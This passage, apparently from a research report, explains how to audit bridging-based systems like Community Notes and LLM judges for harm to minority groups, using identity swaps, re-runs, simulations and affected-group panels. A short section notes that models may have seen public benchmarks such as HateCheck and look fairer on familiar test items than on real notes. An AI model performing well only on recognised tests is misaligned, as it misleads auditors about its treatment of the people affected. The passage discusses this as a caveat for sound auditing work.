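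An earlier stage can also cause a gap that a test of a later stage misses. Suppose an automated writer produces notes for 60% of false posts about Baptists and 40% of those about Sikhs, and half of the notes for each group are published. A test of the raters would find no gap, but readers would see corrections to 30% of the false posts about Baptists and 20% of those about Sikhs. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation, where a biased scoring model filters everything the pipeline produces.

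In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had language models extract the relevant facts from a case, then used a short program with a fixed rule to decide the verdict. This reduced the flip rate from 5.5% to zero for Kimi-K2.5 but raised it from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 extracted the facts inconsistently. These figures combine changes of identity, credentials and wording, so they don't show the effect on identity gaps alone, but they do show that a neutral rule at the end of a pipeline can't guarantee neutral results.

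Fasching and Lelkes (2025) make a similar point about thresholds in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. Mistral's moderation service appeared to flag any text that scored above 0.629, whatever group it named. Using the same threshold for every group does not ensure equal treatment, because the service could give the same sentence different scores depending on which group it named.

### What tests of current models have found

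Wang and Song's test is the most informative recent one because it uses the same sentences for every group and reports each group separately. They took 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, from HateCheck, a set of short sentences for testing hate speech detectors. Each template has a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they submitted every version to four language models from Chinese providers. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 95%.

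| Model | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | No clear gap |

Hy4 gave mixed verdicts on about 34 of the 325 hateful templates, and in 30 of them it missed the version about women. For example, it treated a sentence about not being able to stand "women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 22 of the 30, its explanation for the version about women called the remark personal or denied that it targeted a group, but its explanation for at least one other group cited protected status. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but it shows the standard that a human moderator would see.

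Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Listing protected groups in a judge's instructions could therefore weaken protection for an outside group that isn't on the list.

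Basu and Chakraborty's results are more reassuring. They tested 11 models on ten kinds of decision, including whether to remove content. Changing a person's name or stated demographics flipped 2.2% of verdicts on average, compared with 5.8% for changing a source's prestige and 5.0% for rewording the same facts. They estimated the background noise at 5% from 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym.

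Each model judged only about 100 identity pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had no flips, but that is compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 3.6%. The noise estimate is also rough, since it implies that changing someone's ethnicity affects verdicts less than changing a comma, which should not happen. An average over many kinds of names could also hide a larger gap for one religious minority.

The finding about prestige also matters for outside groups, because the best evidence about a small congregation may come from its own website or a community newspaper. A judge that favours famous sources could reject many of the notes that protect the congregation. An identity-swap test would not detect this because it keeps the sources the same.

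Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for the call-centre software company Observe.AI, had 18 models assess 3,000 real call transcripts. The average flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across models. These averages cover 13 kinds of change, including the worker's politeness and past performance as well as gender, ethnicity, religion and disability, so they don't measure identity bias alone. More accurate models weren't necessarily more consistent, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

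*Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of how language models rate potential marriage partners in India, also found that an instruction to be fair had a limited effect. With male evaluators and female candidates, Llama-4 rated same-caste matches 1.61 points higher than cross-caste ones, and still 1.08 points higher when told to ignore caste. This is one of the few measurements for a group that the left–right axis doesn't represent, although rating a couple is quite different from judging a note.

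Swap tests can also detect bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model on identical answers, changing only the person described in the question. The model scored the answers about 0.24 higher on average when that person was white instead of black, or male instead of female. The scale has no natural unit, so the practical size of this gap is unclear, but a language model trained on such scores could learn the same preference. A bridging system that trains its note writer on predicted approval carries a similar risk.

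Changing the speaker instead of the target can also matter. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added clues to the speaker's ethnicity and found that models' verdicts on hate speech sometimes flipped, though less often for larger models. Community Notes contributors are anonymous, but dialect can reveal something about who wrote a note or post.

### How the method developed

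Identity-swap tests of text classifiers began as a response to toxicity detectors that often treated the name of a minority as a sign of abuse. To measure this problem, Dixon and colleagues (2018) used templates to generate about 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic. The problem comes largely from the training data. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that in one collection of real posts, annotators had labelled 85% of sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups as hate speech. A classifier trained on such posts can reduce its errors by treating the term as evidence of hate speech.

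Garg and colleagues introduced a measure for this problem in 2019, called *counterfactual token fairness*. In the form that Hartmann and colleagues use, it is

score of the sentence with the majority group's term − score with the minority group's term

A negative result means the minority term raises the sentence's hate score. If "I am a straight man" scores 0.10 and "I am a gay man" scores 0.34, the result is −0.24. That is also the average Hartmann and colleagues report for terms for gay people in their 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services. They used 25,738 sentence pairs based on Dixon's templates and 9,190 based on real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service and both datasets, whereas terms for Latinos often lowered it.

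The gaps were mostly smaller in text that was already hateful. A sentence that scores 0.97 because of its other words can't score much higher, so changing the group hardly affects its score. An auditor who tests only extreme examples could therefore miss a bias that appears in milder ones.

In HateCheck (2021), Röttger and colleagues found that a fine-tuned language model misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. Wang and Song found the same weakness five years later in models with very different designs. Dixon's original problem has also persisted. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's Perspective detector correctly identified 87 hateful samples about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. This wasn't a swap test, so the wording of the samples may explain part of the result.

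Researchers later applied the method to general-purpose language models. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic varied the age, gender and race of the person in hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They found discrimination in favour of women and non-white people, and against people over 60. In a 2024 study of chats, OpenAI kept the user's request the same and changed the user's name.

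Fasching and Lelkes tested many more groups, inserting 125 group names into more than 1.3 million sentences and submitting them to seven moderation systems. Hateful sentences scored an average of 0.82 when they named a sexual orientation, 0.74 for a religion and 0.72 for a disability, but only 0.58 for a social class. Caste wasn't one of the 12 categories. The models tested are now outdated. Some of the group names were slurs, which push scores up, so part of the gap between categories may reflect how many slurs each one contained.

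### When the swap changes the meaning

Critics object that changing only the group named in a sentence can change what the rest of the sentence means. A proposal that members of a group should register with the police sounds absurd if it concerns golfers, but it is a threat to a group whose grandparents were arrested with the help of such a register. A judge that treats the two versions differently may be correctly accounting for that history. Slurs cause the same difficulty, because many groups have no slur of similar force.

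Hartmann and colleagues consider a swap fair only if the two terms are equally neutral and neither interacts with the rest of the sentence in a special way, for instance by evoking a stereotype. They therefore used 34 pairs of neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences.

Wang and Song's results show how items that are not equivalent can exaggerate a gap between groups. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On templates that existed for every group, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

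The 10.4% still matters because Black users who reclaim a slur lose their posts, even if the cause isn't a different reaction to the same sentence. Leaving out unequal swaps makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes many group-specific harms from the test.

The auditor needs a separate test for those harms, in which members of the group supply the examples and the correct verdicts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) did this with three slurs. Community members labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four general-purpose models and four moderation systems. Adding explicit definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

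The way an auditor writes the swaps also matters. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares letting a language model choose the replacement group with giving it a fixed list of terms. A fixed list lets members of the groups check every term in advance. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used a second language model to reject swaps that changed the meaning, which is practical for thousands of transcripts. But if that model lacks the context to identify why a phrase is threatening to a particular community, it will accept a swap that changes the meaning.

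### Names as clues to class and age

Many tests change a person's name instead of stating a group. Names are more natural, but they can also suggest age, wealth or education. If a judge treats "Jamal" differently from "James", the auditor can't be sure that ethnicity is the reason.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, separates some of these effects. One test changes a patient's gender but keeps the name. Another replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both from a list of Black women's names, so neither race nor gender changes. An auditor of notes could use this second test as a control. If swapping names within a group flips 3% of verdicts and swapping between groups flips 7%, the named group probably accounts for only about 4 of those 7 percentage points. Using many names from each group, matched for age and class as far as possible, makes the comparison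 more reliable.

Stating the group outright avoids the problem, and it is the only option for some groups, such as deaf people, who have no typical surnames. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added phrases such as "uses a screen reader" to represent disability. They also compared changing the name alone with adding religious or cultural expressions, and found that linguistic clues were a persistent source of bias. A test that only exchanges "Daniel" for "Imran" may therefore miss bias triggered by how people in a community speak.

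### Models that recognise a test

A row of near-identical sentences about minorities is easy to recognize as a test. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so current models may have seen its sentences during training. A model could therefore do well on familiar templates and still treat real notes unequally.

This objection weakens a finding of no bias more than a finding of bias. If training on the test makes a model look fairer than it is, the true gap for women may be larger than the one Wang and Song found. When a test shows no gap, the auditor can repeat it with unpublished templates or real notes and mix the items with ordinary ones. Real texts make it harder to keep the meaning constant, and in Hartmann and colleagues' audit the gaps varied more in real posts than in templates. It is therefore sensible to use both templates and real texts, and to investigate any large difference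 between the results.

Human raters may also guess the purpose of a test. Mixing a few test items with ordinary notes makes this less likely. The auditor should tell raters about the experiment afterwards, since it may have exposed them to false claims about their own community.

### Equal verdicts can still be harmful

In the example with 200 harmful templates, the judge approved both versions of 80. This was its most common mistake, but it adds nothing to the gap or the flip rate. A judge that approved every harmful note about every group would have a flip rate of zero.

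MiniMax had the lowest rate of mixed verdicts among Wang and Song's four models, at 0.9%, but it wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to oppose it. These errors were spread evenly across the groups, so an auditor who looked only for gaps between groups would have missed them. Publishing each group's error rates alongside the gap, using verdicts that members of the group have checked, would reveal such errors.

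An identity-swap test is most useful when both camps share a prejudice, because a bridging score counts that shared prejudice as agreement. The test compares how the same raters react to two groups, and can reveal the prejudice even if no member of either group takes part.

This test doesn't help when raters lack the knowledge to recognise a harm. Raters may also consider both versions helpful and never be asked whether either is dangerous. An auditor can add that question, but people outside the group may not know the answer. The mistranslated prayer has both problems. Suppose the auditor writes a matching note about a Latin hymn, with an equally bad translation. Raters who know neither language would probably approve both notes at the same rate. The test would find no gap, even though the congregation would still have reason to fear trouble at its prayer hall.

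## Re-running the ranking with different raters, weights or axes

Unlike identity-swap tests, which use items that the auditor writes, a *re-run* uses real items and the ratings people gave them. The auditor changes one part of the calculation, runs it again and compares the new output with the old one. This can show, for example, whether a harmful note would still have been published if the affected group's ratings had counted twice.

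X publishes the ratings and code for Community Notes, so outsiders can re-run it. The data doesn't show which group each rater belongs to, so an auditor has to ask group members to volunteer their rating histories or rely on a proxy for membership.

The auditor should first run the original calculation twice, because the fitting procedure usually starts from random numbers and borderline notes may change status between identical runs. If 1% of notes change status this way, a 1.2% change after altering the raters, weights or axes is very little evidence that the alteration had an effect.

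Refitting the whole model for every variation is slow. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, saved time in some of their tests by freezing the estimates for raters and recalculating only the notes. With the factors held fixed, the calculation is close to a simple average:

note intercept = sum of adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + small penalty)

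An adjusted rating is the rating minus the global mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. Using adjusted ratings is a shortcut that works for changes to a few raters but not to the axis.

Re-runs also keep the ratings fixed. If X had published different notes, people would have seen and rated different things, so a re-run shows how the system would have scored the notes using the same ratings, but not what would have happened on the platform.

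### Leaving out a group's ratings

The simplest re-run deletes every rating by members of the group. If a note's status changes, those ratings decided it.

For example, a hypothetical note has 25 ratings and a factor near zero. Twenty non-members give it an average rating of 0.74, and five members give it an average of 0.20. With a global mean of 0.3, its intercept is about 0.33, so it stays hidden. Without the members' ratings, the intercept would be 0.44 and the note would be shown. The five members' ratings kept it hidden, which is a good outcome if the note was harmful.

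The harmful note with 1,000 ratings gives the opposite result, because it passes the threshold with or without the 40 members. An auditor might conclude that the group has no problem with the system, although 90% of the members objected. The note's status would also stay the same if the members had agreed with everyone else. The auditor has to report the members' approval rate alongside the re-run to tell these cases apart.

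Removing any five ratings from a note with 25 could change its status. The auditor can check this by removing five random raters from the same camps, repeating this a few hundred times, and counting how often the status changes.

### Giving a group more weight

A group may supply 4% of the ratings but make up 10% of the platform's users. To correct for this, the auditor counts each member's rating *w* times:

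*w* = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the group's current share of the ratings and *t* is the target share. Raising the group's share from 4% to 10% requires a weight of about 2.7. The table shows the effect on the harmful note with 1,000 ratings.

| Weight per member | Members' share of ratings | Approval | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 77.2% | 0.47 |
| 2.7 | 10% | 73% | 0.43 |
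| 4 | 14.3% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 20% | 66% | 0.36 |

The note's intercept falls to the threshold only at a weight of 4, when members have more influence than their share of the population. If the note had dropped out at a weight of 2.7, the shortage of members among the raters would have been enough to explain its publication, and recruiting more of them might have prevented it. Instead, the group is too small to stop this note under the present rule, however many of its members take part. Testing weights above the population share is useful for measuring this, even if nobody would want to run the system that way.

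Giving a group's ratings more weight can't make up for members who didn't rate. If no members rated a note, every weight gives the same result. If two of a note's 37 ratings come from members and each counts four times, those two make up 19% of the total weight, so two careless ratings could decide the outcome.

### Would a measure of rater quality penalise dissent?

Weights can also depend on raters' past ratings. Goyal and colleagues multiplied the note intercept in the Community Notes formula by a *quality weight* for each rater. A rater gets a high weight if, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, they tend to give high ratings to notes the model scores as good and low ratings to notes it scores as bad. If every rater has a weight of 1, the formula is the standard model.

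Goyal and colleagues fitted this model to 45 million ratings of notes on political posts from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. The typical rater's influence barely changed, but the bottom 1% of raters had less than half the normal influence. The differences between raters seem to be real, because when they split each person's ratings in half at random and measured quality separately in each half, the two results correlated at 0.41 overall and at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings.

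The new model also needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to the model's own later estimate. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this measure wouldn't expose a model that converges quickly on the wrong answer. A model might do that if it gave little weight to the few people who understood a note's harm.

They also consider whether the weight might just measure conformity. They answer that the viewpoint term accounts for political disagreement, and that an expert who spots a flaw will gain weight once later raters recognise it too. This argument is reasonable for a false statistic that journalists later debunk, but less convincing for the mistranslated prayer, because most raters will never learn to read the language. They checked the weights for political bias and found little, with averages of 0.98 and 1.01 on the two sides of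 the axis, but they didn't check for bias against religious or other minorities.

Their formula gives an idea of how much a dissenting member could lose:

quality weight = (sum of [note intercept × adjusted rating] + *k*) / (sum of squared note intercepts + *k*)

The constant *k*, which is about 2.2 in their data, keeps the weights of people with few ratings close to 1. Suppose a member rates 50 notes, each with an intercept of 0.4 or −0.4. If her adjusted ratings match all the intercepts, her weight is 1. If they are the exact opposite of the intercepts on ten notes about her community, her weight falls to 0.69, close to the cut-off for the bottom 5% of raters in the real data. Her ratings then count for less on every note, including those about her community. If all five members who blocked the note with 25 ratings had this weight, the note's intercept would rise from 0.33 to 0.38, just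 below the threshold for publication.

An auditor could test for this by calculating members' weights with and without the notes about their group. If their weights are normal without those notes and fall when they are included, the model is treating their dissent as poor quality. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen notes, several times, would show how much the weights vary by chance.

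Goyal and colleagues rejected a simpler method that gives more influence to raters whose ratings are easy to predict. This method, which is similar to Alimohammadi and colleagues' proposal, favoured strong partisans in Goyal and colleagues' data.

### Adding an axis or choosing a different boundary

The auditor can also change which disagreement the system tries to bridge. Andreou and Sirivianos did this by adding a second axis. They found that it captures a real pattern in the ratings, and Goyal and colleagues' results support that finding. In the 2024 data, a second axis reduced the average squared error on hidden ratings from 0.082 to 0.071, while quality weights alone reduced it only to 0.079.

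*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes a 200-dimensional model, fitted to 34.6 million ratings to measure how similar raters are. The similarity scores formed two distinct clusters, which suggests that the main divide dominates even when a model can represent many others.

If adding an axis changes which notes the system would publish, the original result depended on a disagreement that one axis couldn't represent. The group may still disagree with everyone else even if the system would publish the same notes, because the new axis may represent something unrelated to that disagreement.

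An auditor who already suspects harm to a particular group can test for it more directly by naming the group, as Konya and colleagues did. When the 40 members are counted as a third camp, the harmful note's lowest approval rate in any camp falls from 77% to 10%.

The camps should stay on the list of groups to compare. In the earlier comparison, 95% of one camp and 59% of the other approved of a partisan note. If the auditor compared only members with non-members, and both were split evenly between the camps, that note would score 77% instead of 59%. The re-run would then miss the disagreement between the camps.

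A lower score suggests that the group and other raters disagree, but it may also be due to chance. If 80% of all members would approve of a note and five happen to rate it, there is a 26% chance that three or fewer approve. Re-running the rule with random sets of raters in place of the group shows how often chance alone lowers the score. If the score doesn't fall, the members who rated the note found it about as helpful as everyone else did, though they may still have considered it dangerous.

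The available data also limits which boundaries an auditor can choose. Facebook's research dataset of shared links breaks down engagement by political page affinity, age group and gender, according to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024). An auditor could use the dataset to re-run a ranking that bridges men and women, but not one that bridges Hindus and Muslims.

### Ranking within topics

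In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined how bridging would affect 70 million URLs shared on Facebook. A simple version could raise the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links but could also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest that a system meant to keep all topics visible may need to take topic into account when it ranks many of them together.

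The two effects probably have related causes. Reliable websites tend to have politically mixed audiences, so bridging favours them. But even an accurate, careful article about a divisive subject gets less approval across the divide than a good article about gardening, and in a single ranking the two articles compete.

A bridging system can bury subjects that matter to a minority, even if everyone in that minority agrees about them. Left and right may argue about religious dress or gender identity, while the people concerned mainly want to know whether a new rule affects them. The disagreement between left and right lowers the score of everything on the subject, including that information.

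Community Notes shows a similar pattern. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, contributors wrote 100,619 notes about Israel and Gaza and 80,515 about scams. X published 6.3% of the notes about Israel and Gaza (roughly 6,300) and 27.2% of those about scams (roughly 21,900).

To re-run the ranking within topics, the auditor compares each item only with others on the same subject. For example, a feed with ten places might draw on 80 posts about sport, with bridging scores from 0.50 to 0.90, and 20 about attacks on places of worship, with scores from 0.20 to 0.45. A single ranking would fill all ten places with sport. Ranking within topics, with places in proportion to the number of posts, would give eight to sport and two to the attacks. If a post rises in this re-run, its topic was lowering its rank. A post that doesn't rise also scores poorly compared with others on its subject, but it could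 still be the one the affected group most needs to see.

Topic-by-topic ranking makes the subject visible again, but the two posts that appear are still those that both camps like best. They might blame the congregation for the attack, while a warning from its own members stays near the bottom. With a label as broad as "religion", both places might go to posts about restoring a cathedral. Narrower labels help until each topic contains so few posts or ratings that the order is mostly noise. Reserving places for divisive topics could also lose some of the improvement in source quality that Milli and colleagues found.

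The method suits feeds better than notes, because a feed always has to show some posts, while a note should appear only if it is good enough. To publish notes about Israel and Gaza at the same rate as notes about scams, X would have to publish about 21,000 more notes that failed its current rule. Some would be accurate notes that one side rejected, but others would be one-sided or wrong.

For feeds, an auditor could combine topic ranking with justified representation. In a feed with 1,000 users and five places, the guarantee covers only groups of 200 or more, so the 40 members are too few. But if only 150 users rate posts on a topic, it covers groups of 30 or more, and the members would qualify. In experiments by Revel and colleagues with comments about campus protests, enforcing this guarantee gave more people a comment they approved of, without compromising other measures of conversational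 quality.

### What simulations add

Re-runs can't measure how many good notes a system withholds, because nobody knows the true quality of every note. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true quality in advance. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues gave each of 20,000 simulated notes a true helpfulness and a political lean, generated 1.8 million ratings from 10,750 simulated raters, and ran X's open-source code on the results. They matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to the real data.

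The *suppression rate* is the share of truly helpful notes that the system doesn't publish. In a smaller simulation where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it was only 1.3%. With realistically sparse ratings, it was at least 30–40%, even though every rater was honest and neither raters nor notes were polarised. Many of the formula's errors therefore come from too few ratings, which fits the evidence from small languages, where a shortage of ratings was often the main problem.

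Rater bias raised the suppression rate, which exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. The rate also rose when people mostly rated notes from their own side, but fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of published notes were too one-sided to count as helpful in the simulation. Truong and colleagues also found that a fairly small minority of raters acting in bad faith could suppress many more helpful notes.

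These rates depend on the assumptions behind the simulated ratings, but they are still a useful benchmark for an audit, because a high rate of withheld protective notes may reflect a general weakness of the system instead of disparate harm. The simulation can't show whether outside groups fare worse, because it gives each rater a single political position. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that real bias has other dimensions, such as race, gender and age.

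### Testing the audit with inserted harms

An audit may find no harm because the system is safe or because the audit is bad at finding harm. To tell which, an auditor could insert simulated items with a known harm into a copy of the data and count how many the audit flags.

Truong and colleagues tested the publication algorithm against a known truth. Goyal and colleagues replaced some real raters' ratings with careless or partisan ones and checked whether the quality weights identified those raters. In about 96% of pairs of one altered and one honest rater, the altered rater had the lower weight. These tests are only partial precedents for the procedure below, which is a proposal, because neither involved harm to a particular group.

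1. Choose a group and decide what share of the raters belongs to it.
2. Create harmful notes that most members reject and other raters like, along with harmless notes that everyone rates alike.
3. Generate the ratings, matching the number of ratings per note to the real data.
4. Run the scoring code, then give the results to auditors who don't know which notes are simulated.
5. Count the harmful and harmless notes that they flag.

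Even a simple version is informative. Assume that members supply 4% of ratings, that 90% of them reject each harmful note and 20% reject each harmless one, and that the audit flags any note that at least three members reject. The expected results are:

| Ratings per note | Harmful notes flagged | Harmless notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 15% | Less than 1% |
| 200 | 98% | 22% |

With 37 ratings, the median in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, this audit misses 85% of the harmful notes. With 200 ratings, it finds nearly all of them but also flags more than a fifth of the harmless ones. The auditor could improve the rule by using the share of members who object instead of the number, then test it again.

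The detection rate also helps interpret real results. If the audit flags six notes with about 37 ratings each, and members confirm that all six are harmful, the true number of such harmful notes is probably closer to 40, because the detection rate is 15% and 6 / 0.15 = 40. This assumes that real harms are as easy to find as the simulated ones.

The main weakness of the test is that an auditor can insert only harms that somebody has thought of, so members of the group should help to design them. Some of the inserted notes should have no ratings from members, and others should be ones that members rate as helpful but consider dangerous. An audit based only on ratings will miss both kinds, so including them shows how much of the overall harm such an audit could overlook. The test should use a private copy of the system so that no real readers see the harmful notes.

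## Panels recruited from the affected groups

A re-run can't recover judgments from people who never rated, or answers to a question about harm that nobody asked. An auditor can collect both with a *targeted panel*, which means recruiting enough people from the affected group to estimate the group's judgment, showing them real items, and asking them directly about harm.

Panels cost more and take longer than re-runs. They also require decisions that re-runs don't, such as who counts as a member of an affected group, what to do when members disagree, and how much say they should have over what everyone else reads.

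### Setting up a panel

Suppose the congregation in the prayer example has 2,000 members and the auditor can afford to recruit 60. If the auditor asks only the prayer hall's committee for volunteers, it will tend to suggest people who attend often and get on with the committee. The auditor could also reach people who have drifted away by recruiting 20 people through the hall, 20 through a community newspaper, and 20 through advertisements or personal referrals. The recruitment route matters little if the three groups judge the notes alike, but if they differ, a single average would hide a disagreement within the community.

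For larger groups, commercial suppliers can find raters quickly. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, used one to recruit separate pools of African American and LGBTQ raters. (A different Goyal and colleagues studied rater quality in 2026.) The supplier kept the raters' identities and passed on only coded answers, a precaution that matters more when a leaked list could endanger people. But a supplier is unlikely to have many raters from one small congregation.

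Researchers usually screen raters for carelessness, and this can remove the people the panel is for. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or worked at an odd speed. They checked the suspicious answers by hand and excluded 31 people. Unusual disagreement is a poor sign of carelessness when the panel is meant to represent an outside group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues required candidates to get 75% of a screening test right, but left out ambiguous examples about the two groups to avoid imposing a "correct" view of them. An auditor could instead screen only with unrelated questions.

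#### Which items to show

If each of the 60 members judges 40 notes, 12 members can judge each of 200 notes. Twelve judgments are enough to detect a blatant harm, but detecting a ten-point difference on a single note takes about 290 people per group. The 200 notes might include 100 randomly chosen published notes about the community, 50 randomly chosen unpublished ones, and 50 published ones that users had reported.

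Only the random samples show how often the system publishes harmful notes. Suppose the panel finds that 30 of the 50 reported notes are harmful, as are 8 of the 100 published notes chosen at random. The 60% rate measures only how accurate the complaints are. At the 8% rate, if the system has published 1,000 notes about the community, about 80 of them are harmful (with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 150). If the 50 reported notes were the only ones users reported, they missed about 50 of the 80 harmful notes.

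The panel also needs to see alternatives that the system wouldn't have produced. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) explain that most datasets of human preferences ask people to choose between several answers from language models. When a model produced four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values. When they asked for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A grieving person who sees four secular messages of comfort can't show, by choosing one, that they wanted a religious message.

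Panel members who see only the automated writer's drafts can't show that they would have preferred a different correction. The auditor should invite them to write rival notes and to bring in rumours that spread in their own channels but never received a note.

#### What to ask

The wording of a question can hide part of a real difference between groups. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) asked about 630 people two questions about images that AI systems had generated from text prompts. People answered on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

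| Raters | Average harm to you | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Black and White raters differ by 0.43 when rating harm to themselves but by only 0.20 when rating harm to others. The gap between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09. When people estimate how others would react, they are partly guessing about the same general public, which probably brings their answers closer together. An auditor who asked only whether a note might harm "people" could miss half the difference.

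Panel members should therefore answer separate questions about danger to themselves and to others in their community. They should also answer the system's question of whether the note is helpful, so that the auditor can count the notes that members find both helpful and dangerous. An "unsure" option and a request for reasons are worth the extra time. Only 8.4% of the ratings in the image study came with a comment, whereas Zhang and colleagues obtained explanations for 44% of the choices in their dataset. If one member explains that a line is a traditional prayer and a translator confirms it, the auditor can establish the mistranslation without a vote.

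#### Pay and protection from distress

Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on a person's country and education. Rastogi and colleagues paid a flat $22.50 for judging 50 images. Paying people by education would be hard to defend in an audit, since a panel member who left school at 16 may understand the prayer better than a graduate.

Reading attacks on one's own community is also unpleasant work. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues allowed no more than 30% of the comments to be ones that an automated detector scored as probably toxic. They offered raters a chatroom for support and told them that they had been assigned to a pool based on their identity. In the image study, raters first saw only the text prompt and could then view the image or skip it.

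Letting panel members skip notes they don't want to read protects them, but the skipped notes may be the worst ones. If five of 12 members skip a note and four of the other seven call it dangerous, the rate among those who answered is 57%. If all 12 had answered, the rate could have been anywhere from 33% to 75%. The auditor should publish the number of skips and look more closely at any note that many members skip.

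#### A comparison panel

A second panel of non-members, with equal numbers from the left and right camps, should judge the same notes on the same terms. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether a system missed the harm because of the question it asked or because of who it asked. Suppose 90% of members call the mistranslated note dangerous. If 85% of non-members agree, the system's existing raters could have recognised the danger, and adding a question about harm might be enough. If only 10% agree, adding the question would achieve little because most raters can't see the danger.

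### Whether members judge differently

On average, members of a group often judge comments much as everyone else does. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people from neither group rate the same 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and didn't differ clearly from those of the African American pool. The differences were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 and 0.71 times those of the other two pools. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult.

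These averages conceal disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the average rating from each specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This suggests that a rater's group membership matters most for comments about identity.

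However, each pool gave only five ratings per comment, so chance could produce many of the gaps. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two pools from the same population would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Raters of every kind may also disagree more about comments on identity, which would produce more chance gaps on those comments. An auditor can check for this by splitting the control panel at random and counting how often the two halves differ by as much.

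An average can hide differences between groups of raters. In one conversation from the data that Homan and colleagues analysed, a user told a chatbot that they should look for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 (59%) called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive because of generations of racist violence.

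With so few raters, the 95% interval for this 34-point gap runs from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers also chose the example from a large collection. Among 350 conversations with the same numbers of raters, about seven would show a gap this wide by chance. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible here, but an auditor who searched hundreds of notes for the widest gap would need to test the result on new raters.

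The size of the gap also depends on the comparison panel. Of the 56 raters who were neither Black nor White, 36 (64%) called the conversation unsafe. Black raters therefore differed widely from White raters but only slightly from this group. If a bridging system's existing raters are mostly White, the comparison with White raters is the relevant one.

Zhang and colleagues' *Community Alignment* dataset, first released in 2025, extends this kind of work beyond English and the United States. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same item. But the dataset records only which chatbot answer people prefer, not which one would harm them. Its subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity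 are not enough to audit harm to a particular caste or to deaf people.

### Estimating the judgment of small, overlapping groups

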